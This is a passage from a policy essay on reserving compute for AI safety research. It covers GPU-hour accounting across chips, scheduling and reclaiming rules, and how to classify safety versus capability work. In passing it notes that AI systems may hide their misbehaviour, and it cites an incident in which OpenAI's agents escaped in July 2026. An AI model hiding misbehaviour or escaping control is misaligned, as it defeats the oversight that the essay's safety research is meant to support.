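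The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the research compute figures are the least reliable. Whitfill and Wu estimated them from one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

Other models differ on whether to include labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) omits it and makes the pace of algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The paper defends this as plausible and simple. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models as separate possible bottlenecks.

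These disagreements change the estimate of the invented lab's safety effort. If the lab could freely swap compute for labour at market prices, the 11.4 percent of its money that goes to safety would fairly measure that effort. Greenblatt's formula gives 10.7 percent, or between 8 and 13 percent with his alternative exponents. If no researcher could work with less than the lab's average of 100,000 GPU-hours, the safety teams' 5 million hours would support only 50 of their 200 people, and the real share would be 5 percent.

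### Whether safety research needs a different mix

All these models describe research on making AI more capable, and none gives separate exponents for safety research. Some safety work, such as theory or planning for accidents, needs few chips, but other work, such as the Superalignment team's planned automated researcher, needs a great many.

Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could need more human labour because AI may speed it up less than capability research. Success in safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may hide their misbehaviour. An AI agent can run a thousand variants of a training method and keep the one with the best score, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest has no equally reliable score.

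The right number of GPU-hours depends heavily on the mix of people and compute. Under the formula, a team gets the most from its money by dividing it in proportion to the exponents. The invented lab's safety teams have $40 million a quarter and now spend $30 million on people and $10 million on compute.

| Exponents for safety research | Best number of researchers | Best number of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
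| 0.7 labour, 0.3 compute | 187 | 6 million |
| 0.55 labour, 0.45 compute | 147 | 9 million |
| 0.3 labour, 0.7 compute | 80 | 14 million |

With the first pair of exponents, the present mix of 200 researchers and 5 million hours is nearly ideal, and a big increase in compute alone would be wasteful. With the last pair, the teams have less than half the compute they should. A low share of GPU-hours therefore doesn't prove that safety research is neglected. Safety researchers having to wait for chips would be better evidence.

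### Which unit for which purpose

GPU-hours are the best unit for most compute quotas, but some of the goals behind those quotas call for money or staff.

| Purpose | Best unit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee chips to safety teams inside a lab | GPU-hours | The teams get the same amount whatever happens to prices |
| Slow capability research | GPU-hours, including those for AI agents | Agents could replace staff under a limit on headcount |
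| Support universities and other outside groups | Money, with GPU-hours where chips are hard to rent | They also need salaries and data |
| Keep enough people to review AI's work | Staff and their working time | Neither money nor compute guarantees that a person has looked |

Money also suits broad commitments, such as the call for companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It lets a lab choose its own mix of people and chips, which helps if the lab wants good safety research but also leaves room for evasion. The invented lab could raise safety's share of its budget from 11.4 percent to 20 by moving another 200 researchers into the safety teams without giving those teams any more GPU-hours. This would halve the compute available to each safety researcher.

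For a safety floor, a lab should therefore report GPU-hours and staff together. The invented lab's safety researchers are 20 percent of staff but get 5 percent of GPU-hours, so they each have much less compute than their colleagues. This can't be seen from the single figure of 11.4 percent. A cap on capability research needs both GPU-hours and money, because a lab at its limit can still buy data or pay another company to do the computing, which raises its spending but not its own GPU-hours.

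## Counting GPU-hours across different chips and data centres

An hour on a new chip can do several times as much computation as an hour on an old one, so a lab can't check a quota by adding up raw GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen break the count into steps. The lab lists the chips in scope, logs the hours each job uses on each type of chip, converts those hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much compute sat idle. It then publishes its conversion ratios with the results, perhaps every two weeks. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change safety's share, in some cases by a third or more.

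### Which chips are in scope

The list has to include rented chips as well as owned ones, wherever they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, because companies rent out many machines through the cloud. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI subtracts these chips from the total for SpaceX's own lab to avoid counting them twice.

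When a lab is part of a large company, it is harder to say which chips belong to the lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's compute at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides up its chips. A 10 percent floor could therefore mean anywhere from 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Google could also lower the floor by assigning some of DeepMind's chips to another division, unless the rule specified which divisions count.

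Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts the chips used for this in the total for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not in the total for OpenAI, which doesn't. It estimates that including or excluding them could change a lab's total by 10 to 25 percent. A quota should probably exclude any chips that the lab can't switch to research. If the cloud companies' chips equalled a quarter of a lab's own fleet and counted towards its total, a 20 percent cap on capability research would let the lab use 25 percent of its own chips for that research.

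New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes a delay of six weeks to six months after a sale. It estimates that Google owned nearly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only about 3.4 million running. The list therefore needs the date each chip went into service.

### Converting the hours

Epoch AI bases its conversion ratios on how many 8-bit operations (calculations with short, imprecise numbers) each chip is rated to perform per second. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so an hour on it counts as 0.66 H100-equivalent hours. An hour on a GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53.

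Suppose a lab uses 60 million H100 hours and 40 million GB200 hours in a quarter, and its safety teams get 10 million of the H100 hours.

| | Raw hours | Ratio | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 60 million | 1.00 | 60 million |
| GB200 | 40 million | 2.53 | 101.2 million |
| Whole lab | 100 million | | 161.2 million |
| Safety teams, on H100s | 10 million | 1.00 | 10 million |
| Safety's share | 10% | | 6.2% |

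The safety teams would need 16.1 million H100 hours, or about 6.4 million GB200 hours, to reach 10 percent of the converted total. If all their 10 million hours had been on GB200s, their share would have been 15.7 percent.

Raw hours become more misleading as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled. A safety team that kept its old chips could hold a constant share of raw hours while its share of computing power fell every quarter.

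A total expressed in H100s depends on which version of the chip is used as the unit, because some are faster than others. In 2024, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, assessed the machines that a US government pilot programme offered to AI researchers. They included about 29,000 GPUs and 27,500 ordinary processors, and CSET estimated that together they were equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. This implies about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each H100, close to Nvidia's rating for a slower version of the chip. The version Epoch AI uses performs about 990 trillion, which would make the same machines equivalent to about 3,800 H100s.

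CSET also had to handle both GPU-hours and node-hours, because some computing centres allocate whole servers, called nodes. A lab with eight chips in each server would undercount its compute eightfold if it logged node-hours as GPU-hours.

### Estimating the total from outside

Outsiders don't have a lab's logs, but they can estimate its total from electricity. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts with the company's figure of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power among the chip types. The mix matters because some chips do far more computing per megawatt than others.

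| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 watts | 688 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | 1,211 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | 754 |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Working backwards from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000.

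Estimates like these could expose a wildly false total, but they are too rough to enforce a quota. If OpenAI reported that it used 174,000 H100-equivalents for safety, an outsider could only say that this was probably between 8 and 14 percent of its total compute.

### Why the ratio depends on the job

Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, because the chip performs many calculations on each piece of data it fetches. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one, so its arithmetic units often wait. A single request can involve both kinds of work. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, notes that reading a prompt and writing the answer strain opposite parts of the machine.

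AI agents need especially large amounts of memory because the chips must keep the contents of a long session available. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate the commercial use of models. Chips have also improved faster at this work than at arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power. An average H100-equivalent hour could therefore support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier.

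The gap can be much larger for particular chips. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips, the H100's generation, in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's figures for paper speed and power suggest an advantage of only about 1.7 times. NVIDIA is not a neutral source and is quoting its best result, but even a quarter of the advantage it reports would be about three times what Epoch AI's figures suggest.

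A chip's measured speed depends on how the tester runs it, so it can't give a single conversion rate between chips. When SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared the GB300 with AMD's MI355X at three response speeds, the GB300 produced 1.8 times as many tokens per chip at the slowest speed and 1.3 times as many at the fastest. The number of simultaneous requests matters even more. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, which produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 requests at once but only 804 with five, although each of the five was answered about five times as fast.

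In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) accepts a single ratio based on processing speed, which he considers most relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. But memory speed is hard to compare across designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that the usual measure covers data arriving from memory outside the processor, while companies such as Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor.

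A lab under a quota would usually want a low ratio for its newest chips, because this would shrink the total and raise the share of a safety team working on old ones. In the example, safety's share would be 7.1 percent if a GB200 counted as two H100s and 3.8 percent if it counted as five. Under a cap, a low ratio would make capability research on new chips look smaller. Paper ratios are crude, but they are the better basis for a binding rule because a lab can't change them by choosing a convenient test. Labs could publish a second figure for inference alongside them.

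### Idle, reserved and underused chips

Leaving idle compute out of the total slightly raises every other share. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 7 percent of compute is idle and 4 percent goes to research with little effect on capability. That research's share rises to 4.3 percent when only the compute in use is counted.

The difference would be larger if a lab hoarded old chips. Suppose the lab in the example also had switched-off chips that could provide 40 million H100-equivalent hours a quarter. If those hours counted towards the total, a 20 percent cap on capability research would rise from 32 million hours to 40 million, although the extra chips did no work. A quota should therefore exclude idle chips from the total, and the lab should report them separately.

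Spare chips are harder to account for. A large training run needs working chips on standby to replace any that fail, and keeping 2,000 on standby for a quarter takes up 4.4 million GPU-hours. No other team can use those chips in the meantime, so there is a good argument for counting their hours as part of the training run's usage.

A team can also reserve chips without using them. If the safety teams reserve 10 million GPU-hours but use only 7 million, and capability teams borrow the rest, counting reservations overstates the safety teams' use by 3 million. The lab should log borrowed hours under the team that ran the jobs. It should also publish both reserved and used hours, because a safety team that leaves reserved chips unused may lack staff or experiments that are ready to run, rather than compute.

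Finally, a chip can be busy and still work far below its peak speed. Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate this gap, and CSET assumed full use while acknowledging that it is uncommon. GPU-hours don't measure the gap either, which is reasonable for a floor, since a chip running an inefficient job is just as unavailable to everyone else. Counting operations instead would penalise small experiments that are hard to run efficiently. If the safety teams' jobs ran at 20 percent of peak speed and everyone else's at 40, safety's share by that count would fall from 6.2 percent to 3.2.

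If a cap on GPU-hours ignores efficiency, a lab can do more computing without exceeding it. A lab that raised its capability research from 40 to 50 percent of its chips' peak speed would get a quarter more computing from the same hours. A regulator would be unlikely to want to ban such improvements, but it might have to lower the cap over time to offset them.

### Shared jobs and work from outside firms

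One server may serve customers and coding agents and run a safety evaluation at the same time. The lab could split the server's hours among these uses in proportion to their tokens, but a token the model writes often takes more chip time than one it reads. Suppose the model reads 70 million tokens and writes 10 million for customers, and reads 5 million and writes 15 million for a safety evaluation. The evaluation accounts for 20 percent of the tokens, but if writing a token takes five times as much chip time as reading one, it uses 40 percent of the server's hours.

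A lab can't divide a training run this way when the finished model will serve both customers and safety researchers. Dean and Larsen avoid the problem by counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about labs using outside compute to get around a limit, and want each lab to state in its disclosures that it isn't doing so. The count should also include ordinary purchases. When a supplier doesn't disclose its GPU-hours, Casper and colleagues would let the buyer estimate them from the market value of compute. If a lab pays $30 million for machine-generated data and assumes that half of the price covers chips, it has bought about 5.5 million H100 hours at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, or 4.2 million at the advertised rate of $3.53. Both estimates are rough, but they are much more accurate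 than leaving the purchase out of the count.

### Old chips for safety teams

Conversion prevents a lab from counting an old chip as equal to a new one, but a million H100-equivalent hours can still be less useful on old chips than on new ones, often because the old chips have less memory. Epoch AI counts the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s or 8 H200s just to store the parameters, and running it takes additional memory. A safety team with a small allotment of old chips might therefore be unable to run the lab's best model.

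The American pilot programme had a similar problem. About 87.5 percent of its computing power came from Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. CSET noted that AI projects could use Summit for only a limited part of its running time.

A floor could instead guarantee safety teams the same mix of chips as the rest of the lab. In the example they would get 6 million H100 hours and 4 million GB200 hours, which is 10 percent whatever ratio the regulator chooses. Some teams would want a different mix, so the lab could let them trade new chips for a larger number of old ones, as long as the teams made that choice themselves.

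### Seven accounting principles

Legal thresholds give developers a reason to keep the count low, and a cap on capability research would do the same. Casper and colleagues had such thresholds in mind for their seven principles, which the table adapts to a quota.

| Principle | How it would apply to a quota | Gaming it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything spent on a project | Capability research includes failed runs, experiments and data generation | Reporting only the final training run |
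| Leave out free, open resources made by others | A lab doesn't count the compute behind a public model it downloads, but does count its own recent releases | Releasing a half-finished model so that its compute no longer counts |
| Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society | Such work stays outside the cap if the lab can justify the exemption | Relabelling capability research as safety work |
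| Allow reasonable estimates | The lab estimates the hours behind services it buys and explains its method | Treating unknown hours as zero |
| Require itemised reports | The lab lists its exemptions, estimates and conversion ratios | Hiding doubtful items in a single total |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | A spending limit accompanies the cap | Buying human-written data to save GPU-hours |
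| Update the rules regularly | The regulator reviews ratios and definitions every three or six months | Exploiting rules that no longer fit the technology |

Casper and colleagues defend using estimates and exempting open resources mainly as practical necessities. They would still count a developer's own open releases from roughly the six months before a project began, because otherwise the developer could publish a partly trained model and then finish training it privately.

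The first principle responds to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that recommended a narrower count in 2024. The Forum's count would have covered only end-to-end training, excluding repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then leave out substantial parts of their work. Using GPU-hours settles part of this dispute, because an abandoned experiment occupies chips just as a successful one does.

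Updating the ratios can change safety's measured share even if the lab changes nothing. If a regulator raised the ratio for a GB200 from 2.53 to 3 mid-quarter, safety's share in the example would fall from 6.2 percent to 5.6 percent. The regulator should therefore fix the ratios before each reporting period begins.

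## Running a quota inside one organisation

Once a lab has decided how to count its GPU-hours, it still needs rules for whose job runs next when there are more jobs than chips. Universities, nonprofits and government computing centres have used such rules for years, and their experience is the closest thing to practical evidence on compute quotas. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a university cluster, has customers who would pay for the same chips, which gives its managers much more reason to take from a research team's share.

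### How research clusters divide their chips

Under guidelines approved in 2024, the Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, gives 70 percent of its cluster to its directors, its investigators and the associate faculty who have helped pay for the machines. Graduate students get 12 percent, research fellows 11, other associate faculty 6 and some undergraduates 1. These shares are averages over several months, so a group may use more or less on any given day.

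Professors can also buy a larger share for at least $300,000, on terms far more exact than OpenAI's pledge. Someone who pays for 5 percent of a year's purchase gets a credit for 5 percent of its computing power for as long as the machines work. If 8 of 144 chips fail after the warranty ends, the credit shrinks to 5 percent of the remaining 136.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a cluster only for safety research. According to its *CAIS Compute Cluster*, more than 150 researchers share 80 of Nvidia's A100 chips, about half a chip each, and have produced around 100 papers. The cluster no longer takes new outside applications. *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* sets no limit on a full project's GPU-hours. Instead, staff approve every project in advance, and project leaders must report on their research three times a year to keep their access. Anyone who runs work outside the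 approved directions faces suspension. Advance approval suits a small community whose staff can read every proposal, but it would be slow in a lab that runs thousands of experiments a week.

Governments usually award hours to projects. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives scientists time on supercomputers at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Oak Ridge's computing centre reported that the programme received 143 proposals for 2026, asking for more than 141 million node-hours, and chose 75 projects (OLCF, 2026). The department reserves 60 percent of the machines' available time for INCITE, which commits 10 percent of allocatable time to researchers who earned their doctorates in the past ten years. Both are minimum shares already in use, and they are easy to run partly because anyone can check the date of a doctorate, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether an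 experiment counts as safety research.

Britain's *AI open access call* (2026) offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer to projects in fields such as medicine, fusion and materials. The total of about 8 million GPU-hours is enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. Applicants review one another's proposals, and officials then use a partial lottery to choose among the strong ones. UKRI, the national research funder, has a separate route that gives newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months to test their code.

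A lab could copy this split by letting safety researchers start small experiments without approval and sending only the large ones to a committee. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, also proposed more review for projects that use more compute, but their reason was that the resulting models could do more harm.

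The American programme they were commenting on, known as NAIRR, began with the 2024 pilot, which relied mostly on the ageing Summit supercomputer. It has supported over 800 projects, according to the NSF, the US science foundation. The pilot's early figures show why the size of a cluster is a poor way to announce a quota. The pilot had roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents, but CSET found that AI projects had access to only about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. CSET could assign most of those hours to particular machines and converted them to 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which all the machines together could have done in ten days at full speed. If a lab announced that its safety teams had "access to" a cluster of 20,000 chips, outsiders would know equally little about how much compute the teams received.

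The table compares four of these arrangements.

| Cluster or programme | What users get | Who decides on access | What happens to unused time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner Institute | A share, delivered through priority in the queue | The institute, mostly by affiliation | Others use it, and the user's priority rises |
| Center for AI Safety | A place in the queue, with no limit on hours for full projects | Staff, project by project | Users have no allotment to lose |
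| INCITE | Node-hours | Expert panels and an awards committee | The centres may take part of it back |
| UK open access call | GPU-hours for 6 or 12 months | Other applicants, officials and a partial lottery | Projects must use their hours before they end |

### Fair-share scheduling

Slurm, a program that many research clusters use to queue jobs, can give priority to teams that have used less than their share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the original formula:

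priority = 2^(−usage ÷ share)

Usage here means the team's portion of all recent computing on the cluster. A team with a 20 percent share that has used 20 percent scores 0.5. If it has used 10 percent, it scores 0.71 and its jobs move up the queue. If it has used 40 percent, it scores 0.25.

The main advantage of this method is that no chips have to stand idle for a team that has nothing to run. But the score only ranks waiting jobs. If a training run holds every chip for a month and the lab doesn't allow interruptions, even a safety team with a perfect score has to wait for the run to finish.

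Slurm's fair-share calculation also gives old usage less weight, and administrators choose how quickly that weight halves on their cluster. The half-life is one day at Michigan State University (MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*) and a week at Arizona State (ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*), and in 2021 it was two weeks at a US energy laboratory (NLR's *Slurm Fairshare Refresher*). After three weeks, a job would count for about a third of its original usage at the energy laboratory, an eighth at Arizona State, and practically nothing at Michigan State.

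This is a serious problem for a quarterly floor. Suppose a training run leaves a safety team without compute for ten weeks. The team's score rises towards its maximum of 1, but at Arizona State's setting it would be nearly as high after three or four weeks. The scheduler doesn't record that the team is owed millions of hours, so the lab needs to keep its own running total.

Other settings can weaken a team's position even when its share stays the same. At the energy laboratory, fair share made up about half of a job's priority, and the rest came from factors such as the job's size and service level. Under that weighting, a safety job with a fair-share score of 0.71 and zero on every other factor would have an overall priority of about 0.36. A capability job with a fair-share score of 0.25 and the maximum on every other factor would have a priority of about 0.63 and run first.

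A team's place in the organisation also affects its priority. In SchedMD's worked example, two users have never run a job, yet one scores 0.75 and the other 0.125, because colleagues in the second user's part of the organisation have already used more than their share. A safety researcher whose account sits inside a large training department could score low for the same reason. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes Slurm's newer default method, which is stricter. It ranks accounts by their share divided by their usage, and puts every member of a higher-ranked account ahead of every member of a lower-ranked one. A lab should therefore give safety its own account at the top level.

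Fair-share scheduling isn't enough to enforce a cap, because capability teams could go far beyond their share whenever other teams left chips free. A capped lab has to set a hard limit and accept that some chips may sit idle.

### Use it or lose it

When a centre awards hours instead of priority, many projects use them late or never. NERSC, a large computing centre run for the US Department of Energy, told users near the end of the first quarter that over half of its projects had used less than 8 percent of their time and more than a fifth had used none (NERSC, 2024). The year before, the median project had used 46.5 percent of its allocation by October, with almost 80 percent of the year gone, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. To use the rest, it would have had to compute at 2.6 times the pace that spreads an allocation evenly over the year. One project can do that, but the machine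 isn't big enough for most of them to do it at once.

Other projects run out of GPU time. NERSC found that about 24 percent of projects had used at least 90 percent of their initial GPU award by October 1, 2024, and only 40 percent were on pace to use that much by the end of the year.

The centres respond by taking hours back. In OLCF's example, an INCITE project at Oak Ridge that has used 5 percent of its million core-hours by May 1 loses up to 285,000 of them. Argonne has the same thresholds but decides case by case after talking to the researchers, according to ALCF's *Pullback Policy*. Under DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, projects in a third programme that had used less than 10 percent of their allocation were due to lose a quarter of their unused balance on November 1, 2026. Researchers get two weeks' warning and can ask for an exemption.

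NERSC's 2024 rule is a better model for safety research. Each project forecasts its use by quarter, and if it uses less than forecast, NERSC takes back half of the difference. A team that plans to spend six months building tools and then run one huge experiment loses no hours if its forecast says so. The hours NERSC takes back go to the research programme that awarded them, for its other projects. A lab should offer unused safety hours to other safety teams first, or every delay in safety work would give the capability teams more compute.

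Taking back unused hours, however, teaches teams to use them up on work of little value. *Sharing research compute*, an unsigned document with some recollections of Google, describes the problem. The managers who enforce quotas don't know how valuable each experiment is, so a team with hours to spare may fill them with low-value "sweeps", which train a model repeatedly with slightly different settings. Teams have more reason to do this if managers base the next quota on current use. Google occasionally held sprints called "utilization code yellow", in which managers urged people to use up their allocations. Teams could then report full use even though the company gained little from the extra computing.

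An unsigned account without dates or figures can't show how common this was. But the incentive exists, and a safety floor that counted only hours could strengthen it. Checking whether chips are busy doesn't solve this, because a pointless sweep keeps them busy. For example, the University of Malaya's computing centre, DICC (2026), may cancel a job that uses less than 20 percent of its allotted resources for a third of its running time, but this catches only jobs that leave chips idle.

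The unsigned document suggests rewarding teams for staying under their quotas. Google did this with air travel, where people who spent less earned points towards upgrades. For a safety floor, the reward would have to be more compute later. If it were money or staff, a lab that wanted the chips back could reward its safety teams for not using them.

### Lending and taking back

Google Brain, formerly one of Google's AI labs, let researchers trade compute. In a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), former staff say researchers used credits to buy chip time at prices that changed with demand. Researchers also pooled their credits and borrowed from teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Lenders give up almost nothing in such loans, and teammates can return the favour.

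The arrangement was less secure when the company wanted the chips. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023. It still has a pool for individual researchers, but Andrew Dai, one of those former researchers, says compute in the pool becomes scarce when the company trains large models. Dai says that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a big training run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai left to found a startup and may not be neutral. Google says it has a rigorous process for directing compute to its most important priorities.

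Dai also says that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model, because leaders find those requests easier to approve. If the same leaders controlled a safety quota, safety teams would probably drift towards fixing the next product too, even if they received their full quota.

Safety teams should still be able to lend chips they don't need in a given week. The lab could use those chips for any job that can stop at short notice, and leave the chip-hours in the safety teams' account. A team that lent 1,000 chips for a week would keep a claim to 168,000 chip-hours. A lab that borrowed freely could end up owing the safety teams many chip-hours, and would then have to find enough chips to provide them.

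### When a team needs its hours all at once

Suppose a lab has 100 million GPU-hours in a 13-week quarter and guarantees 10 million to its safety teams. That is an average of 4,579 of the lab's about 45,800 GPUs running day and night. The teams spend the first ten weeks building tools and running small tests, which takes 4 million GPU-hours. To use the other 6 million in the last three weeks, they need 11,905 GPUs at once, or 26 percent of the lab's total.

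If a training run is using most of the lab's chips by then, the safety teams can still have 6 million hours left in their quota and be unable to use them. Whether they get chips depends on rules that aren't part of a quota set in hours.

| Rule for the last three weeks | Chips the teams can use | Hours they get in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the number of chips | 11,905 | 10 million |
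| At most twice the average | 9,158 | 8.6 million |
| At most the average | 4,579 | 6.3 million |
| Half of the shortfall removed after week ten, as at NERSC, if the teams forecast steady use | 8,242 | 8.2 million |

Under the strictest limit, the teams lose more than a third of their quota without anyone refusing a request. The lab could let them carry the missing 3.7 million hours into the next quarter, when they would need an average of 6,269 chips. Unlimited carry-over would let the lab keep postponing its obligation, much as OpenAI's four-year total did. NERSC mostly avoids this by letting allocations expire at the end of the year, with an exception for one programme (NERSC (2023)). A fairer rule for a safety floor would depend on why the hours went unused. Hours that a team requested but didn't get should carry over, with a deadline for the lab to supply them, while hours that nobody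 requested could expire. The lab would have to log requests as well as usage.

Planning solves much of the problem. INCITE asks applicants for a table of milestones with the node-hours, storage and dates for each, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. The Kempner Institute lets researchers reserve a large number of chips for a limited project, but it may pause these reservations or schedule them outside the two weeks before major conference deadlines, when everyone else needs the cluster. If the invented lab's safety teams announced their big experiment in week one, managers would have ten weeks to arrange the training run around it.

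Some safety work is too urgent to plan in advance. After an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, researchers might need thousands of chips within days to find out what went wrong. The UK call lets officials pause projects for urgent national needs, with as much notice as they can give. A lab could give its safety teams a similar right to interrupt capability research, with limits on the number of chips and days so that they don't use it for ordinary work.

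### What to guarantee besides hours

A safety quota should therefore state how many chips the teams can use at once and how much notice they must give. In the example, a guarantee of 12,000 chips for three weeks in every quarter, with a month's notice, would have been enough. The chips would also have to be connected closely enough to work on one job, since 12,000 chips spread across five data centres may be useless for a single large experiment.

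Limits on individual jobs can rule out the same experiments. The Center for AI Safety stops jobs after 48 hours unless staff have approved a longer run, and its scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. These rules make sense when 150 people share 80 chips. INCITE, by contrast, looks for projects that need about a fifth or more of a supercomputer's chips, memory or other resources. If a lab copied the Center's settings, its safety teams could test many small models but might never get to study a large one.

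Teams also need resources that a quota of GPU-hours doesn't include. Heim and Anderljung recommended that NAIRR let researchers spend their compute budgets on large models hosted by other organisations, because many important models would be available only that way. Inside a lab, the equivalent is the right to run the newest unreleased models, with access to their internals where the research requires it. The Kempner Institute provides engineers for its largest projects but generally makes researchers pay for data storage. A safety team would have a similar expense if its quota covered only chips.

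Finally, safety teams need someone who can overrule a refusal to give them compute, which the Superalignment team lacked after Sutskever left. At Kempner, a committee decides on reservations, and its decisions are final. A lab could set up a committee too, but if the people responsible for the next model controlled it, safety teams would have the same problem as the Superalignment team. The lab should at least record how long safety jobs and capability jobs of the same size wait for chips. If safety jobs wait three days and capability jobs wait three hours, the quota isn't working, however much compute safety teams have received by the end of the quarter.

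## Deciding which work counts as safety or beneficial research

Someone must decide which jobs count as safety work before a scheduler can prioritize them. Labs have reasons to define safety work broadly. Under a safety floor, a broad definition lets a lab meet its quota with work it was doing anyway. Under a cap on capability research, it lets the lab exempt work from the limit by calling it safety. OpenAI broadened its definition in this way in its reply to the senators.

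### Why the line is hard to draw

Many experiments make a model both safer and more capable. If researchers train a model to notice its own mistakes, for example, it will mislead users less often and also write better code. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks regulators will struggle to separate them because they know much less than the lab. The lab knows why its researchers ran an experiment, how well it worked and whether the people training the next model copied the method, while the regulator mostly knows what the lab wrote in the project description.

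Sometimes even the lab can't tell in time whether a project should count as safety research. An interpretability study, which examines how a model works internally, might finish in March and help the training team in September, after the lab has reported the compute hours as safety research.

The type of computing doesn't determine whether work counts as safety or beneficial research either. A job that trains nothing can still make a lab's systems more capable, because some gains come from outside the base model, as Goemans and colleagues point out. Better software for the agents that run safety tests might make the lab's coding agents more productive too.

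If a regulator avoided these judgements by counting any project that raises a model's score on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as safety research, it could end up counting work that only makes models more capable. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks largely track general capability, so a lab could raise its safety score just by training a more capable model.

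Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a test of specific capabilities. This helps separate safety from capability, but capability can still affect the score. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who asks for the right dose of a drug, and a model with more medical knowledge will probably give a safer answer.

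*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions two other problems: evaluations that use a fraction of the compute that models get in real use, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders. Benchmark scores can help a reviewer, but someone still has to decide what each project is for.

### When in doubt, count it as capability research

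*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) begins with what a definition needs to achieve. Limiting the compute for "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel or rearrange their work to avoid the limit. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

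The simplest definition that meets these conditions would count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition may be worth having, because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from capability research, but suggest dropping one or both exceptions if they prove too hard to judge.

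In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield prefer to count too much as capability research, because they think missing work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than including some that doesn't. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which keeps the rule manageable but would let through a small experiment that led to a big improvement.

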